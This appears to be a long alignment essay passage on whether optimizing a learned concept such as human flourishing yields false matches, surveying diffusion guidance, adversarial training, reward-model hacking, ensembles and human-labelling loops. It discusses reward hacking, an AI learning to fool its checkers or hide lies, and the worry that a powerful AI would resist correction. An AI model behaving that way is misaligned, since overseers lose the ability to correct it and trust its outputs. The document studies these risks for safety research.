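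Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, replied that a planner could also work by sampling. A diffusion planner combines a generator that models realistic plans with an evaluator that scores how good they are, and giving it more computing power doesn't make it search for the most facelike face. He suspected that the brain plans more like this than like an explicit search through a world model. He expected a failure of such a planner to look something like a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse when someone had asked for a happy person. This would happen if the generator had become much better than the evaluator, so he proposed improving the evaluator along with the generator.

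The researcher Ege Erdil said that people avoid maximizing the discriminator because they know it would give unrealistic images. His point was that connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that can't handle unfamiliar inputs is dangerous. He also thought that an AI that only sampled from human behaviour would be limited to plans people might think of and would repeat their mistakes. Cannell answered that the planner could learn from futures imagined by its own world model as well as from recordings of people.

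The defender of Soares accepted that guidance keeps images realistic, but said it does so by trading some quality for typicality. The judge still pushes towards the most facelike image, and the generator limits how far the result moves from typical images. Little is lost with faces, because a good example of a face is also a typical one. The defender predicted that if a face classifier guided a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, it would be very difficult or impossible to get a good face that wasn't nightmarish. Cannell himself observed that stronger guidance makes a diffusion planner's plans score higher but look less and less realistic.

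Grace and Soares were answering different questions. Her argument is good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept without leaving out an obvious part, but the flourishing scenario already assumes this. The results from image networks support Soares, since an unrestricted search for the highest classifier score usually ends in static or a fooling image. The remaining dispute is over how strongly a generator can be guided toward a high score before it produces something similar.

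### What stronger guidance does

In a one-dimensional example of this trade-off, let x measure how far a plan is from the average in the direction that raises its score, and suppose ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator's pull towards ordinary plans is then −x. If the judge pushes upwards with a constant strength γ, the two balance at x = γ. With γ = 2, about 2% of ordinary plans would exceed the average generated plan, and with γ = 6, only about one in a billion would.

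The generator had to learn the pull at x = 6 from training data that contained almost no plans that far out. If it had learned only half the correct pull, −x/2, the balance would be at 12. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reports this kind of failure in image models. As the guidance becomes strong, errors in the generator's learned pull matter more and the samples leave the range of the training data. In a diffusion model guided by a classifier for everyday objects, a measure of how far the final images fell outside the range of its training data also rose as the guidance got stronger.

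Strong guidance also fails to produce the distribution it is supposed to. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, in certain simple mixtures, increasing the guidance moves samples to the boundary of the wanted category instead of its most common members. This closely resembles edge instantiation, although the system is a sampler rather than a planner. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that both kinds of guidance work by pushing samples away from places where categories are easily confused. Guided images therefore tend to be hard to mistake for anything else.

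The boundary effect doesn't apply to every category. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extended the analysis to many dimensions and many categories, and concluded that samples concentrate at the edge only for "surface classes", which are roughly those on the outside of the collection. When other categories surround a class, they push its samples back from several sides. Flourishing may well be a surface class, because people would label the lives in the videos from bad to good, and no category would lie beyond the best lives. Nothing on the far side would then stop guidance towards higher scores.

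Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about a model that has never seen faces, and the related evidence is mixed. Diffuser's V-shaped paths show that a generator can make something new from familiar parts, so a model trained on dogs, dolls' clothes and statues might put together a reasonable face in the same way. The cartoons show that a diffusion model can also produce a style of image missing from its training data, though not a realistic one. Both results were fairly close to what the model had learned. If a good face needed parts that resembled nothing in the training images, the guiding classifier would have to supply them, and a classifier alone tends to produce static.

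For an AI planning people's future, the missing faces correspond to kinds of good lives that have never existed. A generator trained on history could combine the health of one society with the friendships of another, but it would be much less reliable at generating lives that required something entirely new.

### When a good future would be unfamiliar

The defender of Soares considered typicality constraints "fatally flawed" for planning, because most good futures would seem strange to people today. A planner trained on the plans of 1750 would have assigned very low probabilities to electric lighting and the eradication of smallpox. Blocking everything improbable would have prevented some of the greatest improvements in human life along with the false matches. The AI's forecasts are also imperfect, so in practice the constraint would apply to the plans themselves, and the AI could do nothing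 very different from what people had done before.

Cannell thought retraining would solve this. As the planner learned from its own imagined futures, new kinds of plan would become familiar to it, and people can imagine strange futures without much difficulty. But retraining also changes what counts as ordinary. Suppose a filter accepts plans up to 3 standard deviations from the average, and each round of retraining recentres it on the plans the AI has just made near that limit. After ten rounds, the AI could be 30 of the original standard deviations from where it started without the filter ever rejecting a plan. If the engineers refuse to retrain the filter, it will eventually reject even sensible plans because the world has changed so much.

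Erdil also worried that a network trained to produce humanlike plans might instead learn to produce plans that look humanlike to whoever checks them. Image generators are unlikely to learn this, since making a normal face is easier than working out how to deceive a viewer. But human planning is so complicated that deceiving the checker could be easier than imitating it. Cannell replied that nobody had observed this in networks trained to copy people playing Minecraft, though plans in a game are much easier to check than plans for a society.

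Typicality can also favour a bad outcome. In Byrnes's example of an AI that stops society from ever changing again, each person's day might look much like days in the training videos. This future would satisfy a constraint on outcomes more easily than a future in which people's lives kept improving. A constraint on plans would be more useful, because ordinary people don't take over the world to prevent change. But the AI could approach the same result through many ordinary decisions, such as declining to fund a new technology or renewing an old rule, each of which would satisfy the constraint.

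These drawbacks are much smaller for limited tasks such as running a clinic. Even designing a new solar panel need not require a strange plan, because engineers already have ordinary ways of doing it, such as testing materials and building prototypes. The AI can produce an unfamiliar design while acting as engineers normally do.

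## Retraining the detector on what the search finds

Soft maxima, thresholds and typicality constraints leave the detector's mistakes in place and try to keep the planner away from them. Engineers could instead use the planner to find the mistakes and then correct them:

1. The planner searches for plans that score very highly, without carrying any of them out.
2. People judge how well each plan fits the concept.
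3. The engineers add these judgements to the training examples and retrain the detector.
4. The planner searches again, and the cycle repeats until people agree with the scores of the plans it finds.

In the earlier linear example, the weights (3, 4, 12) fitted every training video because the third number, which registers simulated people, was always zero. The planner's highest-scoring pattern was about (23, 31, 92), which scored 1,300. If people label this pattern 0, one round of retraining corrects the error by changing the third weight from 12 to about −2.1, and the planner stops choosing the pattern. But the planner then moves to the new maximum at about (55, 74, −38), in a region that nobody has judged, since no labelled example has a negative third number.

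### Robust image classifiers

Image researchers run a version of this loop called adversarial training. For each photograph x with label y, a search looks for the small change δ that most increases the classifier's error. Training then adjusts the weights w to

minimize the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + δ), y)

where ε limits the size of the change. Nobody has to label the altered photographs, because the method assumes that such a small change leaves the right answer the same.

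*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained this way. Fooling it took changes that made sense to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. In 2019, Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues found that searching for the strongest activation in such networks gave recognizable pictures, without the regularizers that ordinary networks need. Training against small errors near real photographs therefore also changed which images far from those photographs the network scored highest.

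In 2018, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how far this retraining could go. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work against small changes to natural images, given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* sided tentatively with Christiano in 2024, because the animal photographs that Gaziv and colleagues altered had changed people's judgements as well as those of robust networks.

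Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give less reason for optimism. The best of the four leading robust classifiers they studied correctly labelled about 80% of ordinary photographs, but only 62% when an attack could shift each colour value by up to 4/255.

They then searched for images further from real photographs. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two categories, such as lion and race car, and evolved the inputs to an image generator until one classifier favoured "lion" and the other "race car". This worked for every combination they tried, although some needed extra runs. Sixty people chose between the two categories for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten judging each image.

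People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each classifier matched people only about half the time. The average across the four classifiers had to be one half, since the two in a pair always gave opposite answers. But a classifier that saw the images as people do would have matched them most of the time, and none of the four did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted, agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers that did better on standard robustness tests were no closer to human judgement.

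Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training directly controls errors only within a small distance of real photographs. A planner looking for new kinds of good future would spend much of its time beyond that distance. Training the generator on real photographs, which is a kind of typicality constraint, didn't prevent the errors. Reznik and colleagues suggest that classifiers might do better if they learned what each category's images look like, instead of only how to tell categories apart, but nobody has tested this on a comparable range of images.

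### A simulator that supplies the answers

In robotics, a simulator can label what the search finds. Agrawal and colleagues used two methods to retrain the world models that their planners had exploited. Online world modelling runs the planner's proposals in the simulator and adds the results to the training data. Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator, because it trains the model to predict the recorded result even after small worst-case changes to the recorded states and actions.

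These are the success rates of gradient search on the three tasks where they tried both:

| Task | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

On the two tasks measured by similarity, the adversarial method scored 39 on the rope task, the same as sampling, and 79 on the particle task, one point below sampling.

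Online world modelling more closely resembles the retraining loop for a concept detector, but it helped on only one task in three, even though its labeller was always right. Correcting the score on the plans a search finds may leave it just as jagged around them, so the next search finds another false peak nearby. However, both methods correct forecasts, and a simulator can't measure how good a future would be.

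### Reward models that learn from attacks

For language models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the human labeller with a second reward model. They trained an attacker to write answers y that maximize

R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y)

while keeping R₁(y) above the average score of an ordinary answer. R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the second one, and λ was around 10, so the attacker mostly looked for answers that the second model scored very badly.

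It found different faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data of smaller reward models and retrained the models from scratch. Each pair ranked a good ordinary answer above an attack. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the new rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. In a test with a simulated true reward, the best quality they reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more attacks made the results worse,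 perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

An attacker may find nothing because it has no new strategies to try, even if the detector still has flaws. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained reward model with a fresh search. They were training a language model to reply to patients in counselling, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but quality on a separate benchmark peaked and then fell, and by the end about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

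They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply with one of these habits lost to a reply without any, and added them to the 30,000 original ones. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before on ordinary test comparisons (78.6%, up from 78.5%). When they trained the language model again, quality rose and then fell as before, and most of the bad habits were new.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, another language model read 32 replies and could write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. The final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. This method can act only after a bad habit has appeared, which is tolerable for clumsy replies but not for an irreversible plan. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a scorer and the system it trains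 can also adapt to each other until the exploitation is harder to detect but still present.

In *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), the reward model reads a video generator's internal activity, much as Byrnes's detector would read an AI's. With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28. Refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos made them livelier at first, but then they almost stopped moving.

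The training stayed stable when Su and colleagues added two anchors. The main reward gave no incentive to raise a generated video's score beyond that of a real video with the same description, and another term brought the generator's activity closer to the activity that the real video caused. The first anchor resembles satisficing and the second a typicality constraint, so the result is evidence for retraining combined with other remedies. It covers only short searches, because the comparison of anchors used only 100 further training steps.

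### Ensembles

Engineers could also train several detectors and average their scores. If each of k detectors has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

In the earlier worked example, false matches had scores with a standard deviation of 30, and the best of a hundred scored about 75. With 400 independent detectors, that standard deviation would fall to 1.5. The best false match among a million plans would then score about 3.8 and usually lose to the best ordinary plan, which would score about 4.9. But if the detectors' errors on false matches had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would stay above 21 however many detectors were used, and the best false match would still score more than 50.

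*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking by bringing the combined score closer to the true reward on the starting model's answers. But detectors trained on similar data tend to share mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned school mathematics from the average verdict of four models, including itself. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the average verdict kept rising.

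Disagreement between detectors can also be a warning, since a plan they disagree on is probably unlike their training examples. In one of Bukharin's tests, disagreement correlated with true quality at −0.70 for the attacker's answers but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so it was useful mainly when it was large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

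### Two ways to ask people

Most of these methods avoid human labelling by assuming that, for example, a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, or an answer that a second reward model scores very low is probably bad. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that this would work for judging whole situations, because a superintelligence could make changes of any size. The alternative is to ask people, which is slow and expensive when a detector needs many examples.

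Byrnes has suggested that a detector might occasionally need more labelled videos to keep up as the AI's world model changes. For strange plans, he considers two ways of getting a judgement from people. In one, a simple monitor shuts the AI down when it detects an edge case and prints out the AI's internal activity. The programmers then work out what the AI was thinking about and set the valence themselves.

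Byrnes calls this example slightly silly, mainly because he doubts that anyone will have good enough tools for reading the AI's thoughts. With an image classifier, the programmers could look at the picture, but an AI's plan might be billions of numbers that refer to things no person has thought of. Feng's 2026 method for turning directions in a model's activity into text makes reading such a plan somewhat less hopeless, but a single direction is far simpler than a plan for a society.

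Byrnes's other option is an AI that wants to ask people about doubtful cases. People who are trying to help someone will check what that person meant without needing an alarm to prompt them. An AI that also wanted to help could use all its intelligence to notice doubtful cases, explain them clearly and learn when people like to be consulted.

He objects that "seek clarification" is also a learned concept. The AI would have to decide what counts as seeking clarification when its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, or when the wording of a question determines the answer. A planner that maximized this concept could find false matches, such as a leading question that gets quick approval for the Sims future. The monitor would protect people even if the AI's motives were wrong, but the wish to ask is itself a motive and could be wrong too.

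Christiano has argued that such an AI would correct itself. If it roughly wants to be helpful, it will also want to fix the ways in which it isn't, so it would improve from a broad range of starting points. Byrnes doubts this, because the AI's idea of what it means for people to want something could drift, and the AI would use that same idea to check itself. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and thinks a powerful AI will care about outcomes in a way that conflicts with accepting correction. Byrnes doesn't accept that argument either, since an AI could care about both outcomes and other things. He is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

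### Futures with no right label

Stuart Armstrong calls the process of refining a concept as the world and the AI's understanding of it change "concept extrapolation". An AI that did this well would learn an idea of flourishing from videos of present-day life, then keep extending it to new situations in the way that people would want. According to Byrnes, Armstrong appears optimistic that this is achievable.

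Byrnes thinks detecting an unfamiliar case is easier than deciding what to do about it, because there may be no correct answer to learn from. Most people would say that a game of The Sims contains no human flourishing, but it is much less clear what they should say about a future of people merged with computers, or of superintelligent octopuses. Two careful labellers could disagree, and the same labeller might answer differently after a year's thought. A retrained detector would still give such a future a definite score, but the score would depend on whom the engineers asked and when.

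### Wentworth and Byrnes on new concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful that people could understand what they were judging. He thinks natural concepts summarize information that recurs in many places. Someone who measures bright light outside a house can predict bright light outside an office across town, and "daytime" names what the measurements have in common. Since these patterns are in the world, different minds should tend to find them.

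Byrnes objected that a powerful AI would invent concepts that people don't have, including concepts of things that don't exist yet. Wentworth agreed but expected them to be of the same kind as human ones. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow, but could understand it after seeing some. If the AI's new concepts are like that, he thought, it should be straightforward in principle to model how people would reason about and value them.

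Byrnes replied with the example of an em, a computer emulation of a person's mind. If someone asked him for permission to make ems, he would have to decide whether he cared about their well-being. He would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice which thoughts made him feel concern. An AI with humanlike innate drives could do the same, but anyone who could build that AI would arguably have already solved the safety problem.

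Wentworth answered that the AI needs only to predict the result of such reasoning, without having the drives itself. Byrnes thought this sounded like putting a humanlike AI inside another AI as a subroutine. He argued that the outer AI would be redundant if the inner one never wanted anything bad, and might not notice if it did. Wentworth thought, with low confidence, that whatever generates human values could probably be separated from the rest of human reasoning. He wanted to separate them because people also make mistakes about facts. For example, a person might ask for a simple fusion generator and never think to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb.

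If Wentworth is right about concepts, labellers could understand an AI's strange plans once someone explained them well, which would remove one serious obstacle to retraining. But they might still not know which label to give, because a person can fully understand what an em is without knowing whether a world of ems would be good.

### What the loop can miss

Retraining can correct only the errors that the current search finds. Suppose the engineers in the worked example search a million plans at a time and retrain the detector until only one plan in ten million is a false match. A final test with a million plans would select a false match only about 4% of the time. If the AI could later search 100 million plans, about ten of them would be false matches, and the search would select one of those 98% of the time. The engineers would have to keep repeating the loop as the AI improved, and each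 new search would have to finish before the AI acted on its results.

Even a very long retraining loop can leave large gaps. The Go program KataGo trained by playing an enormous number of games against itself, and so against an opponent that was trying to beat it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an opponent that trained with less than 14% as much computing as KataGo and beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. KataGo's self-play had never produced the kind of play that defeated it.

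The labellers can also be wrong. Human judges agreed that 83% of the attacks on one of Bukharin's reward models had worked, but the language model Llama 405B agreed on only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that AI judges are fooled by some of the same answers as the reward models. People can be misled too, as the altered animal photographs showed. FAR.AI warned that a system may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick people.

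Byrnes describes a related problem with labelling an AI's own actions. If people mark an action as dishonest whenever they notice a lie, their labels can't distinguish lying from getting caught. The detector may learn to penalize only the lies that people would notice.

Mistaken labels can make the next round worse. Suppose the planner presents 100 false matches, and people reject 95 but approve the other five because those plans look wonderful from the outside. Retraining lowers the scores of the 95 and reinforces the high scores of the five. The planner then proposes more plans like those five, and the same people will probably approve them again.
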